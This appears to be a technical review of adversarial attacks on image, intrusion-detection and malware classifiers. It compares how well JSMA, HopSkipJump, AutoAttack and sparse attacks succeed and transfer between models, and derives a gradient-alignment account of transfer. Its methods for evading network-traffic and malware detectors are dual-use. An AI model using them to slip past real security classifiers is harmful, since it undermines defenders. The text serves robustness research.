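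Researchers trained nine kinds of classifier on NSL-KDD and attacked them with Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time. The models included logistic regression, a small neural network, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods.

| Models | ZOO | Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
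| Logistic regression, neural network | Highly vulnerable | Above 86% |
| Linear support vector machine, decision tree, random forest | Resistant | Above 86% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0% | About 53% |
| XGBoost (combines many trees) | Moderately vulnerable | Above 86% |
| Nearest neighbours | Resistant | Above 86%, with large changes |
| Label spreading (labels a point from similar ones) | Moderately vulnerable | Above 86%, with large changes |

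ZOO failed on trees because a tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so a tiny change usually gives an estimated gradient of zero. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack avoid this problem by working at the decision boundary, where the label changes. This doesn't explain ZOO's failure on the linear support vector machine, whose underlying score changes smoothly, so the way the software exposed the scores may also have contributed.

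The results don't show which of the two label-only attacks is more effective, because their success rates were similar and their query budgets were unequal. HopSkipJump used far fewer queries but took much longer to run, so the better attack depends on whether the defender limits queries or the attacker is short of time.

The last column also omits differences in perturbation size. When the attacks had a target label, the adversarial examples for most models stayed within an L∞ distance of 0.2, a fifth of each feature's range. Nearest neighbours and label spreading required larger changes. The researchers describe these two models as robust, but that is true only of the distance required, not of the attacks' success rate.

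Attacks like JSMA that change few features seem well suited to tabular data. L2 distance adds up changes in columns that measure different things, while L0 distance counts how many attributes the attacker has to alter. An attacker also usually controls only some columns, and it is easy to restrict a feature-by-feature attack to those. The researchers did not test JSMA, though they plan to. It needs derivatives, so it could attack the neural network but not the trees or the nearest-neighbour model directly.

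An attack that changes only a few columns can still produce an impossible connection. One-hot encoding splits NSL-KDD's protocol attribute into several columns, with a 1 for the protocol in use and 0 for the rest. A small L∞ perturbation might turn TCP = 1, UDP = 0 into TCP = 0.9, UDP = 0.1, which describes no real connection. JSMA with θ = 1 might set UDP to 1 and leave TCP at 1, which would mean that the connection uses both protocols at once. Its pair search can't switch from TCP to UDP in one step, because it moves both features of a pair in the same direction.

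Other attributes summarise many connections over a period of time, so an attacker can change them only by sending different traffic. A malicious connection must also still do its harm after the change. The researchers applied none of these limits when attacking the nine models, although they intend to hold some features fixed in later work. The success rates therefore measure how easily rows of numbers can fool the classifiers, but an attacker may be unable to produce traffic that matches those rows.

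### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

An attack can fail because the input has no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation or because the attack did not find one that exists. Both cases count as failures in the success rate, so a model's measured robustness is only an upper limit, and a stronger attack could lower it.

Combey and colleagues provide an example with JSMA. They trained three MNIST networks, each on data that included 20,000 added adversarial examples from a different version of the attack. They then attacked all three networks with every version.

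| Network trained on examples from | Success of JSMA | Success of Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| Weighted JSMA | 77.6% | 92.0% |
| Taylor JSMA | 76.4% | 87.4% |

The second network resists just 8% of Taylor JSMA attempts, but someone who tested it only with JSMA would conclude that it resists 22%. Testing only with the weaker attack would also put the networks in the wrong order, since the first network is the least robust of the three against JSMA but the most robust against Taylor JSMA.

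Some defences make attacks fail through gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attacker needs without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation is the best-known case. In its original evaluation on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 0.5% as the defence's main setting, the temperature, rose from 1 to 100. Carlini and Wagner attributed this drop to the size of the logits. Training at a temperature of 100 had made them roughly 100 times larger, which left the gradients of the probabilities so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

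Carlini and Wagner's attacks take gradients of the logits, and they succeeded on every image even against defensive distillation. For a random target, the number of pixels the L0 attack had to change rose on average from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10, so the defence had hardly moved the decision boundary.

Defences often failed because they relied on gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that researchers broke a group of such defences shortly after a leading machine-learning conference had accepted them in 2018. Adversarial training with single-step attacks such as FGSM had also seemed to resist white-box attacks until researchers found that it masked gradients.

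A label-only attack can help show that a white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker with only the labels can, so a white-box attack that finds fewer adversarial examples than a label-only one has missed some. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the label-only HopSkipJump fooled the adversarially trained MNIST model slightly more often than the white-box I-FGSM did.

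AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as resisted only if all four fail. Suppose PGD fools a model on 600 of 1,000 images, and Square Attack fools it on 500, including 150 that PGD missed. The model's accuracy would be 40% under PGD alone and 25% under both attacks combined. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not stop it. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, also found that no single attack produced the smallest perturbation for every image, and it recommends combining attacks for that reason.

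A combination of attacks can still miss adversarial examples that none of its members can find. AutoAttack also has no version for L0 distance, so it does not test robustness to an attacker who may change only a few features, but by any amount. Researchers who want to test that have to combine sparse attacks instead. σ-zero and Sparse-RS would make a sensible pair, since σ-zero follows gradients and Sparse-RS does not.

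## Which attacks still work on a second model

HopSkipJump fools most of the models it attacks directly, but whether its adversarial examples also fool a second model depends heavily on which model was used to make them. Smagulova, Bacha and colleagues (2024) ran HopSkipJump and six other attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested the adversarial examples on other networks in *Robustness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Different Image Classification Neural Networks*. They did not include JSMA, so the evidence on its transfer comes from experiments with traffic signs and network traffic, which use other models and a different stopping rule.

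### Seven attacks on nine networks

Smagulova and colleagues attacked nine networks of three kinds. Four were VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. Another four were their SpinalNet counterparts, whose final part takes in its input gradually instead of all at once. The ninth was a Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT), which applies convolutions and then uses attention to relate the parts of the image to one another.

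The attacks were FGSM, AutoAttack, Square Attack, HopSkipJump, PixelAttack and two versions of Carlini–Wagner that minimise different distances. PixelAttack changes a single pixel, found by an evolutionary search that needs no gradient. The two Carlini–Wagner versions differ sharply on CCT, so the tables below label the stronger one A and the weaker B.

The transfer tests used only untargeted attacks. This table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, when an untargeted attack ran directly on it. The ranges cover the four versions of VGG and of SpinalNet.

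| Direct attack | VGG | SpinalNet | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0–90.3 | 88.2–90.7 | 98.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner A | 6.4–7.6 | 6.4–7.7 | 7.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner B | 6.5–7.6 | 6.4–7.8 | 40.7 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8–2.2 | 0.8–1.4 | 2.9 |
| FGSM | 9.7–12.4 | 8.4–9.5 | 93.8 |
| Square Attack | 1.7–2.8 | 1.6–2.3 | 18.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.0–14.5 | 6.2–13.2 | 1.0 |
| PixelAttack | 19.6–21.6 | 17.8–19.9 | 84.9 |

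VGG and SpinalNet are about equally easy to fool. HopSkipJump reduced their accuracy to 6 to 15%, which is surprisingly high for an attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies. The attack may sometimes have found no such image. If a network gives every noise image the same label, HopSkipJump has no starting point for images that belong to that class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10.

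### Between VGG and SpinalNet

Smagulova and colleagues then tested each VGG network's adversarial examples on the SpinalNet with the same number of layers, and vice versa. Their tables list two accuracies for each pair of networks, joined by a two-way arrow. The clean accuracies show that the first number belongs to the network named first, tested on examples made on the other network. For VGG-11 and CCT, HopSkipJump's two numbers are 43.04% and 97.90%. VGG-11 labels only 87.96% of clean images correctly, so 97.90% must be CCT's accuracy on examples made on VGG-11, and 43.04% must be VGG-11's accuracy on examples made on CCT.

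The results for VGG and SpinalNet follow the same order. In all four pairs, the network with the higher clean accuracy is also more accurate on HopSkipJump's examples.

| Attack | SpinalNet, on examples made on VGG | VGG, on examples made on SpinalNet |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner A | 78.3–85.2 | 81.1–85.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner B | 85.5–89.1 | 87.0–88.2 |
| AutoAttack | 0.8–2.5 | 0.8–1.5 |
| FGSM | 9.2–11.9 | 10.0–10.6 |
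| Square Attack | 8.1–14.8 | 8.1–14.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 85.7–89.3 | 87.0–88.5 |
| PixelAttack | 60.2–66.3 | 62.3–66.5 |

HopSkipJump's examples barely transfer. They lowered the second model's accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 points, although the attack lowered every source model's accuracy by more than 75 points. AutoAttack's examples lowered accuracy almost exactly as much on the second model as on the first.

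HopSkipJump's reliance on labels alone probably doesn't explain this. Carlini–Wagner B uses the weights, yet its transfer accuracies are within about half a point of HopSkipJump's in all eight pairings. Square Attack uses only scores, and its examples transfer about as well as FGSM's, which come from gradients. HopSkipJump and Carlini–Wagner are both minimum-norm attacks, which stop just past the source model's boundary, while FGSM, Square Attack and AutoAttack are fixed-budget attacks.

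PixelAttack is the attack most similar to JSMA in this experiment, because it also limits the number of changed pixels. Its examples lowered the victim model's accuracy by 23 to 28 points, compared with roughly 70 on the source model. A sparse perturbation can evidently transfer to a similar network even when it changes only one pixel.

The tables list accuracies but not perturbation sizes, which limits what we can conclude about the fixed-budget attacks. A model guessing among ten classes gets about 10% right. FGSM would reduce accuracy to that level if its budget were so large that no network could recognise the images, and the tables have no row for random noise of the same size to rule this out. AutoAttack's results are harder to explain this way, because a victim model that gets fewer than 3% right is doing worse than guessing.

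HopSkipJump's finished examples hardly transferred between VGG and SpinalNet, but they might transfer better if the attacker pushed them further in the same direction. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues' minimum-norm perturbations transferred far better once enlarged. A fair test would therefore compare the attacks at the same L2 distance.

### Examples made on the transformer

With CCT as the source model, HopSkipJump's results look completely different.

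| Attack | VGG, on examples made on CCT | CCT, on examples made on VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner A | 13.1–15.9 | 97.2–97.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner B | 60.9–65.8 | 97.8–97.9 |
| AutoAttack | 70.9–72.8 | 0.9–2.8 |
| FGSM | 73.1–76.2 | 10.6–13.0 |
| Square Attack | 31.7–41.2 | 16.6–19.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 43.0–49.7 | 97.8–97.9 |
| PixelAttack | 86.2–87.8 | 96.9–97.1 |

HopSkipJump examples generated on CCT cut VGG-11's accuracy from 88% to 43%. Those generated on VGG-11 lowered CCT's accuracy by only a tenth of a point, to 97.9%. The SpinalNet networks were similar to VGG, with 44 to 50% accuracy on the CCT examples.

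The most likely explanation is that the perturbations made on CCT were larger. If CCT's boundary lies further from the original images, even the smallest perturbation that fools CCT may carry an image across VGG's boundary, while the perturbations made on VGG are far too small to cross CCT's. HopSkipJump may also have been further from converging on CCT when it reached its query limit, which would leave larger perturbations. The median distance between original and adversarial images for each source model would help to test this explanation.

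Both versions of Carlini–Wagner show the same asymmetry. Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) also report in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* that adversarial examples made on transformers transfer well to other architectures, while transformers resist examples made on those architectures. Transfer can also be uneven between convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, *TREND* (2020) found that examples made on VGG transferred better to ResNets than ResNet examples did to VGG.

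CCT and VGG may differ here in training as well as architecture. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) reports an accuracy of 96.53% on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer CCT, and 98.00% for the same network after longer training. Smagulova and colleagues' CCT also has a clean accuracy of 98.00%, so it was probably the version trained for longer. Their VGG networks were 8 to 10 points less accurate. Separating the two effects would require training a VGG network the way the CCT was trained, or a CCT the way the VGG networks were.

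### An odd result for FGSM

FGSM was much more effective against CCT when the examples were made on VGG than when they were made with CCT's own weights. The VGG examples reduced CCT's accuracy to between 10.6 and 13.0%, about 80 points below the 93.8% that remained after the direct attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that transferred examples beat a direct FGSM attack on a defended MNIST network, but by less than two points.

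Neither FGSM number exceeds VGG's clean accuracy, so we can't determine the direction of transfer as we did for HopSkipJump. We have to assume that the columns keep their order from row to row. If the FGSM columns were reversed, CCT's accuracy on VGG's examples would be 73 to 76%. The problem would remain, because that is still about 20 points below CCT's accuracy under the direct attack.

Different input scaling could produce these numbers. Many image pipelines subtract the average brightness and divide by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. If CCT received images rescaled this way and VGG received ordinary ones, an ε of 0.1 would mean a brightness change of 0.1 on VGG but only about 0.025 on CCT.

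This would account for several rows. FGSM examples made on CCT would be weak on every model, and they do leave VGG at 73 to 76%. AutoAttack could still fool CCT within the smaller budget because it searches much more thoroughly than a single FGSM step, but its perturbations would be too small to do much damage to VGG, which they leave at 71 to 73%.

Gradient masking could also explain these results. If CCT's gradients were a poor indicator of how its output changes with the input, FGSM on CCT would add something close to random noise, while VGG's gradients might still point in a useful direction. The accuracies alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but repeating the FGSM runs with the same change in brightness on both networks would.

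The targeted runs, which were all direct attacks, also cast doubt on the settings. Untargeted AutoAttack cut VGG-19's accuracy to 0.8%, but with a target class it left accuracy at 90.0%, almost the same as on clean images. A target makes an attack harder, but it is hard to explain why the attack would fail so completely at a budget where nearly every untargeted example also fools a second network.

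HopSkipJump's poor transfer between VGG and SpinalNet doesn't depend on the choice of ε, because the attack has no ε to set, and Carlini–Wagner B gives closely matching results. The FGSM, AutoAttack and Square Attack results on CCT do depend on ε, so they are not good evidence that a transformer is easier to fool with another model's gradients than with its own.

### JSMA on a substitute model

JSMA needs derivatives, so an attacker who can only query a model for labels has to run it on a substitute model. Combey and colleagues tested this on a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They trained the substitute by Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, in which the attacker first trains it on a small set of images labeled by the victim model. The attacker then uses the substitute's derivatives to alter these images in ways that quickly change the substitute's output, gets labels for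 the altered images from the victim model, and trains the substitute again. Running JSMA on the finished substitute needs no further queries.

Combey and colleagues also changed JSMA's stopping rule. Because the substitute only approximates the victim, they kept the attack running after the first wrong label until it had changed a fixed percentage of the features. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 features, 1% is 30 features and 5% is about 150.

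The experiment used several untargeted versions of JSMA to attack 1,000 test images. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of attempts that fooled the substitute model and the second is the percentage that fooled the victim model.

| Features changed | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities | Taylor, probabilities | Maximal, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65.9 / 43.0 | 75.3 / 48.1 | 80.1 / 50.3 | 77.0 / 45.4 |
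| 2% | 81.2 / 56.6 | 88.6 / 62.1 | 94.5 / 64.1 | 94.9 / 56.5 |
| 3% | 88.5 / 65.1 | 94.4 / 69.3 | 98.6 / 70.7 | 99.0 / 64.5 |
| 4% | 92.9 / 69.2 | 97.4 / 73.9 | 99.5 / 74.8 | 100 / 69.9 |
| 5% | 96.0 / 71.9 | 98.5 / 76.3 | 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 72.3 |

JSMA transfers well here. The logit version fooled the victim in 43% of all attempts when allowed to change 1% of the features, and in 71.9% when allowed to change 5%. Untargeted JSMA with full access to the traffic-sign network fooled it on about 91% of a different set of images, so working through a substitute lowered the success rate by roughly 20 points.

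Much of this transfer seems to come from continuing to change the image after the substitute's label has changed. When Maximal JSMA changes 5% of the features instead of 3%, its success on the substitute rises only from 99% to 100%, but its success on the victim rises from 64.5% to 72.3%.

The version that fools the substitute most often also does not transfer best. With a budget of 2% of the features, Maximal JSMA has the highest success rate in the table on the substitute and the lowest on the victim. Taylor JSMA does best on the victim at almost every budget, but its advantage shrinks when the attack is transferred. With logits and 1% of the features, it beats ordinary JSMA by 12.7 points on the substitute but only 5.2 on the victim.

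Both numbers are shares of all attempts, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough estimate of the transfer rate over successes. Some images may also have fooled the victim without fooling the substitute, and the published totals don't show how many. The estimate is 65% for ordinary JSMA with logits at the smallest budget. It is 86% for Maximal JSMA with logits, because this version fooled the substitute on just 37% of images and the victim on 31.8%. Despite this high rate, it fooled the victim less often than any other version tested.

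The experiment does not control for errors that would occur whichever features were changed. Setting 150 features to full brightness may confuse a traffic-sign classifier wherever they are, and changing 150 random features would have shown how often this happens. The victim may also misclassify some of the images without any attack. The network that Combey and colleagues attacked directly misclassifies about 4% of clean test images, so if it was also the victim here and they did not filter out those images, up to four percentage points of the result would be unrelated to the attack.

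### JSMA on network traffic

Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) report even higher rates in *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*. They turned recorded traffic from two collections, CIC and UNSW, into 64×64 patches. On each collection, they trained a deep network with nine convolutional layers and a shallow one with three to detect malicious connections. The networks labelled 97% to 100% of the clean test patches correctly.

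They wanted the attacks to transfer, so they modified them in two stages:

1. Run the attack as usual until the source model misclassifies the input.
2. Keep moving the input away from the source model's decision boundary until it is a set distance past it, as long as the total perturbation stays below a limit.

Every attack fooled its source model on all inputs, so the transfer rate is the same whether we divide by attempts or by successes. Each rate is an average over 500 samples. The most useful results are those in which both networks trained on the same dataset. The number in brackets is the typical change per feature, in brightness levels out of 255, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Nowroozi and colleagues list.

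| Source and victim | JSMA | I-FGSM | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, deep to shallow | 61% (2.2) | 80% (2.4) | 77% (2.3) | 80% (2.5) |
| UNSW, shallow to deep | 87% (6.3) | 88% (4.1) | 100% (13.4) | 80% (2.4) |
| CIC, deep to shallow | 92% (1.5) | 83% (2.0) | 87% (2.1) | 44% (2.1) |
| CIC, shallow to deep | 98% (2.0) | 63% (2.4) | 86% (1.6) | 51% (1.3) |

These results are for the largest step sizes Nowroozi and colleagues tried. With a step size one tenth as large, JSMA transferred at 59% and 85% on UNSW and at 90% and 86% on CIC.

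JSMA has the highest rate of the four on CIC, in both directions, and the lowest when the deep UNSW network is the source. The perturbations in those three rows are similar in overall size, so size alone can't explain the change in order. The data, or the features the networks learned from it, must also matter.

Perturbation size helps explain why transfer rates on UNSW differed between the two directions. JSMA's perturbations were nearly three times as large on the shallow network as on the deep one, and they transferred better, at 87% compared with 61%. FGSM's perturbations on the shallow network were almost six times as large as on the deep one, and they transferred at 100%. Nowroozi and colleagues call an attack transferable when it fools the victim on more than 40% of inputs. This is a lenient threshold, because a classifier that guesses between malicious and harmless traffic is already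 wrong half the time.

JSMA's perturbations are small only on average. On the deep UNSW network, they changed some feature by about 90 levels but left nearly all the others unchanged. On the shallow one, the largest change was 227 levels, almost the full range. The experiment does not address whether anyone could send traffic that produces such a patch.

Nowroozi and colleagues also tested pairs of networks trained on different collections. With these pairs included, JSMA's rates range from 43% to 99%. The added figures are hard to interpret because a network trained on CIC may misclassify UNSW traffic even without an attack, and the paper gives each network's clean accuracy only on its own collection, so a rate of 99% could be nearly all transfer or mostly ordinary error.

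The same tables appear to contain copying mistakes. For one pair of networks, the results for JSMA and another attack, L-BFGS, are identical to the second decimal. For the same pair, I-FGSM's transfer rate falls from 82% to 2% between two settings with almost the same distortion. The results for networks trained on the same collection have no such obvious errors, but they also deserve some caution.

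According to Nowroozi and colleagues, an earlier study by the same lead author found that attacks transferred between traffic classifiers only in a few specific scenarios. They attribute the better transfer in their newer study to pushing examples past the decision boundary, which standard attack libraries don't do because they are designed to keep the distortion low. However, they tested the idea on new data sets, which may account for part of the difference.

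### Newer sparse attacks

None of these experiments compares how well JSMA and other sparse attacks transfer. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) compares the transfer of two newer sparse attacks. It introduces sPGD, a form of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels, and tests it against Sparse-RS, the random search that uses only a model's scores. Both attacks could change up to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives their success rates in per cent on two undefended networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

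| Attack | VGG, direct | VGG to ResNet | ResNet, direct | ResNet to VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9 | 28.4 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| sPGD, version p | 58.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| sPGD, version u | 64.9 | 40.0 | 52.7 | 56.7 |

Both versions of sPGD transfer better than Sparse-RS between VGG and ResNet, in either direction. The better version depends on the victim model. Version u fools VGG more often than version p when run directly on VGG, but its examples from VGG fool ResNet less often than version p's.

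Sparse-RS examples made on ResNet fool VGG more often than they fool ResNet itself, and the same is true of version u of sPGD. VGG is easier to fool by changing 20 pixels, which can outweigh the drop in success from making the examples on a different model. A high transfer rate may therefore depend more on how easily the second model is fooled than on how good the attack is.

### The results together

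HopSkipJump and JSMA were tested on different data sets and against different victim models. JSMA's examples were also deliberately pushed past the source model's boundary, while HopSkipJump's stopped at it. Comparing HopSkipJump's loss of 1 to 3 points with JSMA's success rate of 43% or more therefore doesn't show that JSMA transfers better. Much of the difference may come from where each attack stopped.

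In the table, "points lost" is the victim's clean accuracy minus its accuracy on the transferred examples, and "fooled" is the share of all attempts that the victim misclassified. The last column shows which rows can be compared.

| Attack | Source → victim | Budget or stopping rule | Effect on the victim | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | VGG ↔ SpinalNet, CIFAR-10 | Smallest perturbation found | 1–3 points lost | Other HopSkipJump rows, though perturbation sizes may differ |
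| HopSkipJump | CCT → VGG, CIFAR-10 | Smallest perturbation found | 41–45 points lost | As above |
| HopSkipJump | VGG → CCT, CIFAR-10 | Smallest perturbation found | 0.1–0.2 points lost | As above |
| AutoAttack | VGG ↔ SpinalNet, CIFAR-10 | Fixed, size not listed | 86–89 points lost | Not with HopSkipJump at equal size |
| PixelAttack | VGG ↔ SpinalNet, CIFAR-10 | One pixel | 23–28 points lost | Not with the 20-pixel attacks |
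| JSMA, logits | Substitute → traffic-sign network | Exactly 1% of features | 43.0% fooled | The 5% row |
| JSMA, logits | Substitute → traffic-sign network | Exactly 5% of features | 71.9% fooled | The 1% row |
| JSMA | Deep ↔ shallow network, UNSW traffic | Pushed past the boundary | 59–87% fooled | Other attacks on UNSW, if the sizes are similar |
| JSMA | Deep ↔ shallow network, CIC traffic | Pushed past the boundary | 86–98% fooled | Other attacks on CIC, if the sizes are similar |
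| Sparse-RS | VGG-11 → ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 28.4% fooled | The sPGD row |
| sPGD, version p | VGG-11 → ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 43.9% fooled | The Sparse-RS row |

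## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

A perturbation computed from one model's derivatives can fool a second model if both react to the same changes in the input, even though computing it tells the attacker nothing about the second model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, express this as a formula for how much the perturbation raises the second model's loss, and test it on several kinds of classifier.

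### The rise in the victim's loss

Take an image x that both models label correctly. Write g_s for the gradient of the source's loss at x and g_v for the gradient of the victim's loss. A small perturbation δ changes the victim's loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \delta \cdot g_v$$

The attacker can't see g_v, so they choose the δ that raises the source's loss fastest. With an L2 budget of ε, this is a step of length ε along the source's gradient, δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖. Substituting it gives

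$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|} = \epsilon\,\|g_v\|\,\rho, \qquad \rho=\frac{g_s\cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_v\|}$$

The victim's loss therefore rises by the perturbation size times the length of the victim's gradient times the gradient alignment ρ, the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of the source's gradient cancels out because the attacker always uses the largest perturbation allowed.

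ρ is the share of a direct attack's effect that remains when the attack is transferred. It is 1 for a direct attack, because the source and victim are the same model. For CIFAR-10 images, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an alignment of 0.4 would be far above chance.

FGSM uses only the signs of the source's gradient, so its share of the direct effect is slightly different:

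$$\frac{\sum_i \text{sign}(g_{s,i})\,g_{v,i}}{\sum_i |g_{v,i}|}$$

Here 0.4 means the two gradients have the same sign on pixels that account for 70% of the total size of the victim's gradient, and opposite signs on the pixels that account for the other 30%.

Among models trained with the same algorithm, those with longer gradients are easier to fool, whichever model the perturbation was made for. Gradient length is not a reliable guide across algorithms, because multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 makes its gradients ten times as long without moving its decision boundary. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, a logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

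In the formula, a transferred attack can never beat a direct one, because ρ is at most 1. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless saw a transferred FGSM attack beat a direct one on a defended network. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother source model can help the attacker avoid small irregularities in the victim's loss that would trap a direct attack. The formula omits these irregularities because it treats the loss as linear.

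### Why smooth source models work better

Most attacks take many steps, and the loss they climb depends partly on accidents of the source's training set. Demontis and colleagues measure this by training the source model on several samples of the same kind of data and computing the variance of its loss at a given image:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell_s^2\right]-\mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell_s\right]^2$$

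If V is large, the attack may settle on an input whose loss is high only for this one model. That input can fail even against the same type of classifier trained on a fresh sample. V describes how reliably the source's loss guides an attack from start to finish. It is not part of the product formula, which covers a single small step.

They tested the account on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, training the source and victim models on separate sets of 5,900 images. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data, each with 1,000 test images. The models were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each with strong and weak regularisation. Regularisation penalises complexity during training and usually gives a smoother function. They used the forests only as victims because forests have no gradients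 from which to compute an attack.

The strongly regularised version of each classifier had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. As a source model, it produced adversarial examples that transferred better on average. Both differences were statistically significant for every algorithm tested. Training the source models on a fifth of the images hardly reduced transfer.

Gradient alignment also predicted transfer. When the source and victim had well-aligned gradients, the source's perturbation was more similar to the one a direct attack on the victim would have found, and the victim's error was closer to its error under that direct attack. Computing the alignment takes just one gradient from each model, but an attacker who can't inspect the victim can't compute it.

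These results come from two-class problems, and the largest neural network on the digits had two hidden layers of 50 units. They support the formula in the setting where a linear approximation is most plausible. For deep networks on colour photographs, the loss can curve a lot within the perturbation budget, so the alignment at the original image may predict the perturbation's effect less well.

### How far past the boundary?

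The perturbation fools the victim only if it raises the loss enough to change the label. Demontis and colleagues used the model's score against the correct class as the loss, so the label switches when the loss rises above zero. If the victim's loss on the clean image is −m, the example transfers when ε‖g_v‖ρ ≥ m. For a linear model, m / ‖g_v‖ is the distance r_v from the image to the victim's decision boundary, so the condition becomes ρε ≥ r_v.

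Write r_s for the distance to the source's boundary, and let the attack take a step s times that long. The example then transfers when

$$\rho\, s\, r_s \ge r_v$$

At s = 1, the attack only just reaches the source's boundary. The table gives the smallest s that fools the victim.

| Victim's boundary | Alignment ρ | Smallest s that transfers |
|---|---|---|
| As far away as the source's | 0.9 | 1.1 |
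| As far away as the source's | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| As far away as the source's | 0.1 | 10 |
| A third as far away | 0.4 | 0.83, so s = 1 is enough |
| Three times as far away | 0.4 | 7.5 |

HopSkipJump ends just past the source's boundary, so s is barely above 1. Its example can therefore transfer only if the victim's boundary is closer than the source's by at least the factor ρ. If the two boundaries are equally far away, the example fails unless the gradients are almost parallel. VGG and SpinalNet were about equally accurate and equally easy to fool, so few images would have met this condition. This fits the loss of only 1 to 3 points when Smagulova and colleagues transferred HopSkipJump's examples between the two models.

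The last two rows of the table describe the same pair of models with source and victim swapped. The alignment stays the same, because a cosine doesn't depend on the order of the gradients, but the two distances are exchanged. If the source's boundary is three times as far away as the victim's, an example that just crosses the source's boundary also crosses the victim's. To transfer in the opposite direction, the attack would need s = 7.5. Such a difference in distance could explain why HopSkipJump transfers from CCT to VGG but not back.

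For linear models, exact minimum-norm examples for the same image can transfer in both directions only if ρ is 1 and the distances are equal, because both ρr_s ≥ r_v and ρr_v ≥ r_s must hold. Outside that case, transfer succeeds in at most one direction per image, so the two transfer rates, counted over all images that both models label correctly, add up to at most 100%. This limit need not hold for deep networks, but it shows how strongly stopping at the boundary restricts transfer.

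Ending HopSkipJump early leaves a larger perturbation but does not increase s. Each round finishes with a binary search that brings the image back to the source's boundary, so the extra length runs sideways, along the boundary. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.13 after 20,000. If 0.13 is the true distance to both models' boundaries and ρ is 0.4, the example falls 0.08 short of the victim's boundary. If the sideways part is effectively random, it typically moves the image only about 0.01 towards or away from that boundary. A targeted attack starts from a real image of the target class, so what remains of that image may be more useful against the victim than random noise.

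An attacker can increase s without further queries to the source by multiplying the finished perturbation by 2 or 3. Szegedy and colleagues' minimum-norm perturbations transferred far better when enlarged by a factor of about 1.6. In the linear picture, relatively few images had a victim boundary within ρ times the source distance, but many had one within 1.6ρ times that distance.

### JSMA and the features it picks

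The overall alignment of the gradients is a poor guide for an attack that changes very few features. If K is the set of features that JSMA changes, the victim's loss rises by about

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \sum_{i\in K}\delta_i\,g_{v,i}$$

The rest of the victim's gradient doesn't matter. For example, the toy classifier from earlier labels the four-pixel image "vertical" and switches to "horizontal" when pixel 2 becomes brighter than pixel 3. Two victims with the same labels each use only one of these pixels. Victim A outputs "horizontal" when pixel 2 exceeds 0.5, and victim B does so when pixel 3 falls below 0.4. Each victim's gradient has an alignment of 0.71 with the source's.

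| Perturbation made on the source | Source | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 step to just past the boundary (s = 1) | Fooled | Not fooled | Not fooled |
| L2 step just over twice as long | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled |
| JSMA's single-pixel rule, pixel 2 raised from 0.4 to 1 | Fooled | Fooled | Not fooled |

The L2 step changes both pixels and works equally well on both victims. JSMA's change is six times the size needed to fool the source, but it has no effect on victim B. Raising pixel 2 further would not help, because victim B gives it no weight.

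JSMA turns pixels fully white, but this produces a large overshoot here only because changing a single pixel is enough to switch the label. On MNIST, successful attacks took about 16 rounds on average. If each round contributed equally, the last one would push the image at most 7% past the boundary. Ordinary JSMA therefore also stops close to the boundary. The traffic-sign and network-traffic experiments avoided this by continuing to change the input after the source model's label had switched.

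Experiments on malware provide a test of whether models give the same few features similar weight. In Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, the data were Android apps, each described by 1,000 yes-or-no features. The attack was a one-step variant of JSMA:

1. Compute the saliency map once and rank the features.
2. Divide the best features into separate groups of at most 10, with roughly equal total saliency.
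3. Flip the features in each group on their own and record which groups fool the source network.

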